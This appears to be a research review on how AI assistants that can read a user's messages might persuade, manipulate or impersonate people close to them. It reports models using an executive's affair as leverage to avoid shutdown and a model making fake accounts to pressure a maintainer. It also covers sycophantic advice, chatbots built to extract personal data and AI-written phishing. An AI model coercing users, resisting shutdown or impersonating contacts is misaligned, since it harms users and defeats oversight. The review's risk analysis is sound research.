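Personal information added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale when averaged over all three methods, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so this gain was about a twentieth of the total effect. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, roughly five times as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinion.

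The 0.43-point estimate comes much closer to measuring the personalization premium as defined here, because the researchers compared the same kinds of model with and without the data. This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Salvi and colleagues, whose 81% figure compares personalized AI with people rather than with other AI. Their smaller study can't rule out a premium as small as the one the larger study found.

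The larger study's richer methods included nearly everything that Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4, except ethnicity and employment, so missing demographics are unlikely to explain its small gain from personalization. The format may have contributed to that result. Conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted seven turns on average, and a participant who objected to a policy could tell the model why, so even the model with no data received much of the information in the written explanation. A list of facts should help a persuader more when there is little chance to ask questions, as in a short debate or a single message. If so, the weak results for GPT-4 messages tailored to demographics are a little surprising, since a written message allows no questions.

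This means a fact's value to Maya's assistant depends on whether she would have mentioned it anyway. She would probably say she is nervous about losing her savings. She might not mention that she owes her sister money, and she can't report a conversation about her in a group chat she has muted.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

*Tailored to you* (2026), by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the first controlled studies of how personalization affects people over repeated conversations. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. The topics included boundaries with a particular person, a time when somebody had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

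The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first started each day with no memory of previous days. The second received a summary of all the earlier conversations. The third received a profile of the participant's demographics, personality, values, politics, goals, habits and recent life events, which another model had written from a long survey. Both personalized versions had instructions to use this information subtly and not to say directly that they had it. Participants still rated both as clearly more personalized than the first.

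Participants came to feel closer to the chatbot over time, regardless of how much it knew about them. They rated closeness by picking one of seven pictures of overlapping circles, and their choices rose by about 0.15 steps a day. Averaged over the five days, the three groups' ratings were within 0.06 steps of one another. Participants in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful.

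Memory may have led people to reveal more. All three groups said that their conversations had become more intimate by similar amounts. In the transcripts, however, people whose chatbot had memory increased their disclosures faster than those whose chatbot started afresh. They averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, users give an assistant with memory material for later persuasion faster than they realize.

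To test reliance, the researchers offered participants a bonus for listing physically possible uses of a paperclip and had the chatbot suggest some impossible ones. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. On average, the memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions, but this result is exploratory and needs repeating. It could be a sign of trust that a persuader might use, though accepting more good suggestions isn't overreliance.

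On the first day, people with either personalized version were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know people before any rapport exists may put them off. That can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers note in a footnote that the instructions to personalize may have been responsible. The survey group's gap later shrank by about half, and willingness to take advice rose in all three groups.

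The most worrying result is that, after the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. Participants in the memory group and the group without personalization had become less comfortable with human advisers, but those in the survey group had not. The survey group ended up significantly more comfortable with experts than the group without personalization was, and possibly more comfortable with friends. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a person than one that only has survey answers about its user, and so replaces human advisers more easily.

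That explanation is untested, and the trial can't show that chatbots caused the decline because every participant talked to one. But a decline like this would matter for manipulation, because Maya's sister can warn her against the fund only if Maya asks her.

None of the chatbots in this trial had instructions to persuade anyone. The results concern conditions for influence, such as closeness, disclosure and willingness to take advice, so they can't be used to estimate how much personalization adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

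### Training a model on one person's preferences

A company could also train a model on a user's reactions instead of giving it a description of the user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier for a dataset called PRISM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama, and the second used a prompt describing the person. The third was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings.

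On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above ordinary Llama and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so individual training added 1.5 points. Comparing the individually trained model only with ordinary Llama would have overstated the effect of personalization about fourfold, the same error as treating the 81% as the gain from personalization. The model with the personal prompt did worse than ordinary Llama, partly because its answers were shorter. The prompted models were all small or medium-sized open models, and a leading model would probably make better use of a description of the user.

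These ratings measure how much people liked a model, and being liked is not enough to persuade someone. But the training also made both models more likely to flatter users and agree with them, and people rewarded this with higher ratings. El-Sayed and colleagues identified this risk in training on human ratings.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants by having it play each one, using the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. If this worked, a developer could test risky forms of persuasion without exposing anyone to them. The simulated users' overall ranking of the four models correlated with the real one at 0.98, but the method mostly failed for individuals.

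| How the favorite was predicted | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25 |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32 |
| Simulated user, after reading the real person's conversations | 40 |
| The real person's own ratings of the same conversations | 69 |

When the simulated users held their own conversations, they also ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although the order was random. They flattered the models far more than real people did and chose blander topics. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o. But relationship knowledge is valuable because it concerns one particular person, and these simulations were weakest at simulating individuals. A simulated Maya might help show which of two assistants most people prefer, but not whether reminding the real Maya of her sister's remark would make her buy.

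### What the models did not know

These experiments gave models participants' demographics, attitudes, traits, past ratings and earlier chats. None of them gave a model a verified record of a participant's relationships and then measured whether it became more persuasive. Personalization of any kind was rare in the older research, and Hölbling and colleagues found it in only one of their seven studies.

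One of the eight instructions given to the model in the 2025 experiments was to show that other people agreed with the policy, especially people similar or important to the participant. The model had no information about who those people were. The survey in the five-day trial included questions about whether participants lived with a partner and whether they had recently divorced, but not about who the people in their lives were or how close they felt to each of them.

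The memory version in that trial came closest to an assistant that knows a user's relationships. By the fifth day, its summaries could include the participant's account of a draining friendship and of a time when somebody had hurt them, but only from the participant's side. If Maya had taken part, the chatbot would have had her explanation of why her friend was to blame for the quarrel, but no access to what the friend wrote to her at the time and no way to check whether her version was fair. Akbulut and colleagues note that a model with access to something like an email archive may affect people differently.

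The gain of 0.43 points is therefore a poor forecast of what such an archive would add. The archive might add just as little if people volunteer what matters most once they start talking, or if most of the persuasion comes from giving them many general facts. But there is reason to expect more, because Maya's messages would give a model arguments that work only on her, and the names of people whose opinions she cares about. A party affiliation or an age helps it choose among arguments it could have made to anyone.

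## What a record of relationships lets an assistant infer and use

A persuader has to work out which of Maya's contacts matter to her before it can use her messages. Computer scientists had solved much of this problem years before AI assistants could read people's messages, often without analyzing their content.

### Estimating how close two people are

Gilbert and Karahalios (2009), in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, tested whether Facebook activity reveals how strong a relationship is. They asked 35 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, to rate a total of 2,184 of their Facebook friendships on questions such as how strong the relationship was and how they would feel about asking the friend for a loan of $100. They then fitted a model to predict the ratings from more than 70 variables, such as words exchanged, photographs together and mutual friends.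 On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.10. When the researchers split the friendships into strong and weak at the average rating, the model classified 87.2% of them correctly.

That figure is probably too high, because Gilbert and Karahalios tested their model on the same friendships they had used to fit it. *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API* used 18 variables and 1,728 friendships, and correctly distinguished strong ties from weak ones only 65.9% of the time. It distinguished very strong ties from the rest 86.3% of the time, but if very strong ties are rare, a program that never labelled a tie very strong would also be right most of the time.

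In a simpler test, Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013, *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*) asked 789 Facebook users to name their closest friend in real life, then had a model distinguish these friends from an equal number of other friends. The model was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up all the interactions between two people over six months did nearly as well, at 82%. Counting only private messages gave 75%, and counting only public posts gave 76%. A company can therefore make a fair guess at who is close to whom without access to private messages.

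These percentages understate how hard it is to find one person among hundreds. The model wrongly labeled 47 of the 789 other friends, or 6%, as closest friends. At that rate, if Maya had 200 friends on Facebook, the model would wrongly label about 12 of them as her closest friend, in addition to the real one if it found them.

Gilbert and Karahalios also interviewed participants about the friendships for which their model's predictions were furthest off. One participant had hardly spoken to a former partner in six years but rated the friendship at 0.6 because the participant hoped they would become best friends again. The model had predicted 0.11. Another participant rated a trusted friend at 0.96, but the model predicted 0.47 because the two kept in touch by phone and email and had little contact on Facebook.

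The model would misjudge Maya's estranged friend in the same way as the former partner, and only the text of Maya's messages would correct the error. For most close friendships, the text may add little because the counts are already enough to identify them.

### Finding the most important person from links alone

Counting mutual friends, which was the usual way to judge closeness from a graph, works badly for coworkers, who share many contacts because everyone in an office knows everyone else. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2013) proposed a measure called dispersion, which is high when two people's shared contacts don't know each other. A spouse, for example, often knows a person's relatives, colleagues and old classmates, who have no other connection to each other.

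Let u be the user and v one of the user's contacts. The calculation takes every pair of people, s and t, whom u and v both know, and adds up a score for each pair:

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t)

The score d(s, t) is 1 if s and t don't know each other and have nobody in common among the user's contacts except v. Otherwise it is 0. The normalized dispersion, which proved more accurate, is the total divided by the number of contacts that u and v share.

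Suppose Maya has ten contacts. Six are from work and all know one another: her manager, a coworker named Ines and four other colleagues. The other four are her sister, her mother, the estranged friend and a neighbor. The sister knows the mother, the friend and the neighbor, and she met Ines at Maya's birthday party. The mother also knows the friend. No other two contacts know each other.

Maya and her sister share four contacts, who form six pairs. The mother and the friend know each other, so that pair scores 0. Only Maya and her sister connect the other five pairs, so each of those pairs scores 1 and the sister's dispersion is 5.

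| Maya's contact | Contacts they share | Dispersion | Normalized dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Ines | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Manager | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Estranged friend | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking people by how many contacts they share with Maya puts Ines first and the sister behind the manager. Normalized dispersion ranks the sister first but still misses the estranged friend, because the only two people the friend and Maya both know also know each other.

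Backstrom and Kleinberg tested the measure on about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner in their profiles and had between 50 and 2,000 friends. They hid each partner's identity and checked how often each method ranked that partner first. The best version of dispersion gave extra weight to shared contacts who themselves scored highly.

| Method | All users (%) | Married (%) | In a relationship (%) |
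|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual friends | 24.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Dispersion, best version | 50.6 | 60.7 | 34.4 |
| Photographs together | 41.5 | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| Views of the friend's profile | 30.1 | 21.0 | 44.1 |
| Machine learning on links and activity together | 70.5 | 71.6 | 68.2 |

Random guessing would have found the partner at most 2% of the time. Dispersion worked best for long relationships, since it takes time for someone to meet a partner's family and colleagues. Profile views worked better in the first year. A company that has both kinds of data can identify most partners at either stage.

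These results depend on knowing that the user has a partner. Using the graph alone, Backstrom and Kleinberg correctly classified users as single or not 61.6% of the time, barely better than the 59.8% from always guessing the more common answer. Close relatives also produce the same pattern of links as partners do. Among married users, the top-ranked friend was a partner or family member 75.8% of the time. The difference may not matter to a persuader, because the user is likely to value the opinion of either.

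### What contacts reveal about people who never agreed

A person's contacts also reveal something about that person. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 30.9 million public posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They asked how often an ideal program could predict a user's next word from earlier posts.

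They estimated the entropy of each user's writing instead of building such a program. Entropy is the average uncertainty about the next word, measured in bits, and h bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^h equally likely words. The typical user's entropy was about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 97 words, although users had vocabularies of roughly 5,000. A standard formula, Fano's inequality, converts entropy into an upper limit on how often any program could guess the next word correctly. For a program given the user's own posts, the limit averaged 53%.

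The posts of eight or nine contacts gave about the same limit on predictive accuracy as the user's own posts. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts and found a limit of 60.8% from the contacts' posts alone and 64.0% with the user's own posts added. Dividing the first figure by the second gives their best-known result, that 95% of the potential accuracy is available without any data from the user.

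Much of the predictability comes from the English language and from news that everyone is discussing, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that friends reveal 95% of what there is to know about someone. When the researchers replaced each user's contacts with random users, or the contacts' posts with strangers' posts from the same hours, the limit was still 51.2%. That is 80% of the full figure, and real contacts raised the limit by only about 10 percentage points. A limit on guessing words also doesn't measure how well anyone could infer Maya's debts or fears.

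For users who have shared their own writing, contacts add little by this measure. Adding data from the closest contact made users 1.9% more predictable than their own posts alone did. Contacts matter far more when a person has shared nothing, which is why one user's consent to share data can affect other people. Bagrow and colleagues warn that a platform could in principle profile someone who had deleted their account or never had one. They add that the information may go out of date, because friends behave differently once the person has left.

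Maya's sister can refuse to use an AI assistant, but she can't stop the people she writes to from using one. Suppose one person in ten connects an assistant to their messages, and she regularly writes to 20 people. If each of them decides independently, the chance that at least one has connected an assistant is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. That assistant would see only the part of her life that appears in that user's messages. To build a fuller profile, a company would have to combine what it reads in several users' accounts.

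Avoiding everyone who uses an assistant might not be enough either. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of this research, describes attempts to predict people's behavior from strangers who had been in the same places. Friends were generally more informative, but many such strangers sometimes allowed better predictions than a few friends.

### Getting the user to supply what is missing

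An assistant can also fill gaps in the record by talking to the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how well AI models and people uncover hidden information in conversation, using social deduction games in which players try to work out what someone else is concealing. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen said that 16,000 people took part and had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the models "superhuman" at extracting secrets. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published in December, also lists models' ability to make inferences among the main findings of two years of research.

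"Superhuman" implies that the models did better than people, but Gausen gave no figure for the difference, which could be small. The games also test two skills at once, getting someone to talk and drawing the right conclusion from what they say. An assistant that can read Maya's mail needs the first skill less. But the players had a reason to be guarded, whereas Maya confides in her assistant because she wants its help, so ordinary users might give away more than the players did.

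King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to collect personal data got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it than other chatbots did, though a typical difference would be smaller. The underlying study, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), also warns that developers may train models on users' conversations, and that attackers can sometimes extract personal details a model has memorized. When the conversation is about a relationship, some of those details are about another person.

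### What an assistant could do with the knowledge

An assistant that knows who matters to Maya and why could use that knowledge to influence her in several ways. Researchers have tested some of these with human messengers, but hardly any with an AI that had real facts about a participant's relationships.

The best-supported way to influence a user with a record of their relationships is to tell them what people close to them think or do. Seeing photographs of friends who had voted made Facebook users slightly more likely to vote, though this evidence doesn't come from conversations with an assistant. An assistant with years of a user's messages could also quote them selectively, but nobody appears to have measured how much more persuasive this would make it.

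The evidence that guilt and obligation influence people is weaker. All of it comes from messages sent by people, which mixed guilt and obligation with other influences such as trust and fear of exposure. An AI could plausibly influence a participant by mentioning their real debt to a real person, but this effect hasn't been measured. The reminder could even reduce the AI's influence if it annoys the participant.

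An assistant could also choose when to try to influence a user, such as just after a quarrel or a loss. Maya's messages would show when she had argued with someone, and even a graph of who knows whom, without any messages, gives some warning of trouble in a relationship. Backstrom and Kleinberg studied Facebook users in relationships up to a year old. When dispersion failed to identify the partner, the user was about 50% more likely to be listed as single 60 days later. If 10% of users whose partners were correctly identified were listed as single by then, about 15% of the others would be.

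A chatbot may also make a bad moment worse without being told to. In a 119-person pilot for their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. But neither study tested whether people are easier to persuade when they are upset about a relationship. This is plausible but has not been measured for AI, and it would be hard to test ethically because researchers would have to target people in distress.

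An assistant that knows a secret could threaten to reveal it, which is a form of coercion. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described AI's capacity for coercion as "largely hypothetical". In a 2025 Anthropic test set in a simulated company, models used their knowledge of an executive's affair as leverage to avoid being shut down. The executive was fictional, so the effect of such a threat on real users remains unmeasured. That effect would probably depend on whether the user believed the assistant could carry out the threat. The threat would be more believable from an assistant with standing permission to send messages than from one that needs approval each time.

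Finally, a persuader could discourage contact with anyone likely to object, such as Maya's sister. El-Sayed and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI convinces someone that they have no friends and the person harms themselves. Deliberate isolation by an AI is also plausible but unmeasured. The decline in comfort with human advisers during the five-day trial is only indirect evidence for it.

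If an assistant took Maya's side whenever she and her sister argued, the effect could be similar to telling Maya to avoid her sister.

### How flattering advice affects relationships

The evidence about this kind of one-sided support is better because researchers have tested it on people. Akbulut and colleagues summarize several of these studies. In one, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared advice from several language models with crowdsourced human advice. The models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to flatter people and agree with them.

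In separate experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to act generously in a conflict, for example by trying to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that people who were repeatedly exposed to such advice became less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

These trials are stronger evidence than anything available on AI's use of debts, secrets or timing, but both measured what people said about their relationships, and someone who tells a researcher they won't apologize may still do so later. Lower satisfaction also isn't always harmful, since a person who has put up with bad treatment may be right to expect more from a friend.

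People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But when Landes and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice, people seldom adopted advice that came with bad reasons. This may do little to protect them from flattery, because people easily accept reasons to believe they are in the right.

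The results on conflict and satisfaction suggest that an assistant can alter the relationships it has a record of, even without anyone intending it. If Maya's assistant keeps agreeing that her friend was to blame for their quarrel, Maya may put off writing to her. The longer she waits, the lower a program that estimates closeness from recent contact will rate the friendship. Anyone who later studied only Maya's messages with her friend would see the two drifting apart, but no sign that the assistant had contributed.

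Access to both sides of a relationship could also improve the advice. An assistant that had read the friend's messages might tell Maya that her friend had tried to apologize after the quarrel, and Maya might then decide to call her. Researchers could test, without trying to manipulate anyone, whether models flatter users less when they can read both sides.

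## Impersonating someone the user knows

Impersonation means an AI posing as a specific person the user knows. For example, an assistant that has read ten years of messages from Maya's friend could write to Maya as that friend. If she believes the message is genuine, it can have some of the force of one the friend really wrote. Inventing a stranger who wins her trust over several days is not impersonation in this sense, and neither is repeatedly telling her, in the assistant's own name, that her friend was to blame.

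Researchers built most of the systems described below to deceive, but a model can also adopt false identities without being told to. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, one model did this by making fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

### Belief and action

The effect of impersonation depends on whether the user believes the message comes from that person, and on what the user does in either case:

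E = pB + (1 − p)D

Here p is the chance that the recipient believes the message, B is its effect when they do, and D is its effect when they realize it is fake. Both effects are relative to sending no message. D may be negative, because Maya could turn against the fund if she found out that somebody had faked a message from her sister to sell it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people in Maya's position would buy the fund without being messaged. Suppose also that a fake message from a sister raises that share by 12 percentage points among those who believe it and lowers it by 8 points among those who realize it is fake.

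| Share who believe the message | Calculation | Overall effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 8 | −3.0 |
| 44% | 0.44 × 12 − 0.56 × 8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.60 × 12 − 0.40 × 8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 12 − 0.10 × 8 | 10.0 |

On these numbers, impersonation backfires unless more than 40% of recipients believe it. The threshold is higher if the persuader could also make the pitch honestly. If the assistant would gain 4 points by recommending the fund in its own name, posing as the sister does better only when more than 60% of recipients believe it.

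A fraudster can mostly ignore D. Targets wouldn't have sent the fraudster money without being contacted, so if one notices the pretense, the fraudster loses only the chance to defraud that person. But a company that wants Maya to keep using its assistant could lose her as a customer if she notices. The same imitation, believed 44% of the time, might therefore be profitable for the fraudster but worthless to the company.

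The formula leaves out a few complications. Maya might believe a fake message asking about her weekend but doubt one from the same sender asking about money, so p depends on the request as well as on the quality of the imitation. People who believe a fake may also be easier to persuade in general, so comparing believers with doubters doesn't isolate the effect of believing. And a study that ends when Maya buys the fund would miss anything she does afterwards, such as mentioning it to her sister.

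### Passing as a friend in text

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, ran the largest test of whether people believe an imitation of someone they know. They built systems that imitated 12 people using their message histories, and recruited 114 judges who knew the person being imitated. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a system, then decided which it was. Judges took the best system for the real person in 44% of its chats (plus or minus about 9 points), and correctly identified the real people in 71% of theirs.

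The 44% figure is probably too low for a recipient who isn't expecting a fake. The judges knew the purpose of the study and learned the right answer after every chat, and they became suspicious enough to reject the real person three times in ten. Hardly anyone is that suspicious of texts from friends.

The age of the models is harder to correct for, because a model's general ability was evidently not the most important factor. The best system used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on the person's messages and given a memory of their past. Much larger models with the same kind of memory and a sample chat, but no such training, did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5%, largely because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic.

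Judges who often texted with the person were better at spotting the imitation, as were those with more experience of AI. No other recorded trait of the judges made a significant difference, and even siblings and close friends did badly if they seldom texted with the person. Maya reads her sister's messages most days and would notice an odd phrase. An impersonator might therefore choose to imitate Maya's friend, who hasn't written to her in fourteen months, though an unexpected message could also make Maya suspicious.

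Judges consistently caught the systems by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment, because the systems had no such information. An assistant with access to the same day's messages might be able to answer, so this weakness may not last.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players at once, the real person and an impersonator, and has to pick the real one. Groups of three friends first played it without any AI, and the judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. But the rules removed many clues, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could not quiz each other about shared memories.

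The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from 434,085 messages and recruited 20 of his friends, without telling them that an AI would take part. Judges mistook the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating him, but they identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds when he competed against it himself.

Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. Significance at the usual 5% level would have required the judges to agree in at least 9 of the 10 rounds or 15 of the 20. The 95% interval for choosing the real author runs from 43% to 82%, so the system may have been as convincing as the man or may have fooled fewer than one friend in five.

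These judges, too, knew that one player was an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that this made the test harder than everyday life, where people assume others are who they say they are. But other features of the design may have helped the system. Judges had to pick one player even if they found both unconvincing, so they could choose the system without believing it was the author. The author was also answering two judges at once, which may have made him less like himself. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

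Friends noticed that the system used too many emojis, repeated pet phrases and failed to push back when insulted. It also ignored a mention of New Orleans, where the author had travelled with one of the judges. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, and a newer model might avoid some of these mistakes.

How well the judge knows the person also matters. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained and prompted a small model on about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges then ranked the volunteer's real replies among several imitations. Seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies.

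With one volunteer and 12 judges, this study is too small to show how often a fake would succeed, and it tested isolated replies instead of conversations. But it suggests that testing impersonation on strangers would overstate the danger to people who know the sender well. Guo and colleagues also found that additional training captured the volunteer's style, while looking up old messages did more to reproduce the volunteer's opinions. The best systems combined the two methods, and an assistant connected to someone's messages has the material for both.

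A model seems to need only a modest amount of someone's writing to imitate them. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 100 emails were enough to train a model that convincingly imitated the writer. Maya's friend wrote to her for ten years, so her messages from that friend would probably be enough.

Newer models are not necessarily better at imitating a person's writing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, samples of writing by 100 Amazon reviewers. They then used software that measures stylistic similarity to test whether the imitations could pass as the reviewer's own work. Most models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but mainly because it copied whole phrases and sentences from the samples.

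That copying would count against a model in a test of style, but Maya might find a fake message more convincing if it reused her friend's favorite expressions. The experiment suggests that switching to a newer model and asking it to imitate someone is not enough. Its results don't conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, because it had no human judges and no additional training for each author.

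### Cloned voices

Imitating a voice appears to be easier. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who heard a real speaker and an AI copy thought the two were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, listeners recognized the artificial ones only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025), listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real ones to be human.

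The listeners in these studies did not know the speakers. Maya has heard her sister's voice all her life and might notice a wrong intonation that a stranger would miss. But the listeners were trying to judge whether the voices were genuine, which few people do when a relative calls. The recordings were also short clips, whereas a caller has to keep a conversation going. The 80% therefore describes how closely software can copy a voice and is a poor estimate of how many people would believe a phone call. Neither study measured whether anyone would act on a request made in a copied voice.

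### What people do when a friend seems to be asking

The best-known experiment on whether people act on impersonated messages is much older than language models. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007) sent Indiana University students an email that directed them to a page asking for their university password. The email appeared to come either from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from public social network pages, or from an unknown person at the university. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

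Of the 487 students who received the email from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered a valid password. Of the 94 who received it from a stranger, 15 (16%) did. Both percentages are out of everyone who was sent the email, so they measure E, not B.

The result also implies a minimum share of students who believed the email came from their friend. Suppose that students who doubted it still entered their passwords 16% of the time, the same rate as those who received an email from a stranger. Even if every student who believed the email complied, at least 67% must have believed it for the total to reach 72%. That is well above the 44% that the best system achieved with forewarned judges, and a familiar name was enough to achieve it without a language model to imitate how each friend wrote.

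Knowing only who was friends with whom therefore raised the success rate by 56 percentage points. But the students took part in 2005, when people had heard fewer warnings about such emails, and logging in to a university page is routine and takes seconds. Moving $8,000 into a fund takes longer and gives Maya time to phone her sister, so the comparison between friend and stranger is more useful than the 72% itself.

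Later experiments have used AI to write the emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent each of 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email.

| Kind of email | Clicked the link (%) |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12 |
| Written by human experts for the recipient | 54 |
| Researched and written by AI | 54 |
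| Written by AI with some human help | 56 |

The AI matched the experts with much less labor. But each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher figures has a margin of almost 20 points either way, and the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts. The increase from 12% is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but it overstates the effect of personalization because the generic email was an ordinary one, not the best available. The personalized emails used public facts about the recipients and did not pretend to come from their friends. The study also measured only clicks, and clicking requires less trust than giving away a password.

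A follow-up study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers and succeeded with 11% of them. The earlier study's rate was 54%, but the two studies used different messages and recruited different people, so the difference isn't evidence that older people are more careful.

No published trial has combined the two approaches by having a current model pose as a participant's real friend and then measuring what the participant does. Multiplying the 44% from one study by the 72% from another would not give a valid estimate, because the 72% already accounts for people who didn't believe the email and the calculation would count disbelief twice.

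### When it helps to be taken for a human

Impersonation also hides that the sender is an AI. This may not make the message more persuasive, because in some experiments people resisted persuasion by machines less than persuasion by humans.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who tried to change their minds. The partner was always a language model, but the researchers told some participants that it was another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

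Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. People enjoy changing another person's mind but see little point in trying with a machine whose position seems fixed. Arguing leads people to think of new reasons for their own view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The experiments support this account because the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes, so the advantage might be small.

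Two other sources support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Lu, Tormala and a colleague in which people were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought the message came from an AI, though people can be receptive to a view without being persuaded by it. In the debates for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, according to the magazine Reason. But those beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and most participants who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly, so the effect of believing the opponent was an AI is hard to separate from the effect of GPT-4's arguments.

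Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs had conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against 955 participants' conspiracy beliefs, introducing it as either an AI or an "expert". The label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected they were talking to an AI, and they changed their minds about as much as those who thought they were talking to a person.

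Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot weakened these beliefs more when it was presented as a human than as an AI. Their 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some discussed it with a chatbot presented as an AI, and others with the same chatbot presented as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points out of 100 with the AI label and by 13.8 with the human one. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

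However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the 13.8 points are an estimate of B, the effect on people who believed the pretense. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters and estimated E. About 182 people remained in Ballot and colleagues' human-label group, so p was roughly 182 / 269, or 68%. If the doubters had not changed their minds at all, the human label would have lowered confidence by 0.68 × 13.8, or 9.3 points, on average. Its advantage over the AI label would then be 1.4 points instead of 5.9. That advantage would disappear if the doubters had become 4.4 points *more* confident in the theory. The exclusions may also have left the most gullible people in the group, as the researchers acknowledge, in which case 13.8 would be too high for people in general.

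The subject of the conversation probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. People have little at stake in when to exercise and may be happy to let a machine decide, but they may want a human when the question concerns their health. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that attitudes to AI could have worsened between the earlier and later experiments. Maya's savings are closer to the health case than to the exercise case, but no one has run the experiment with money.

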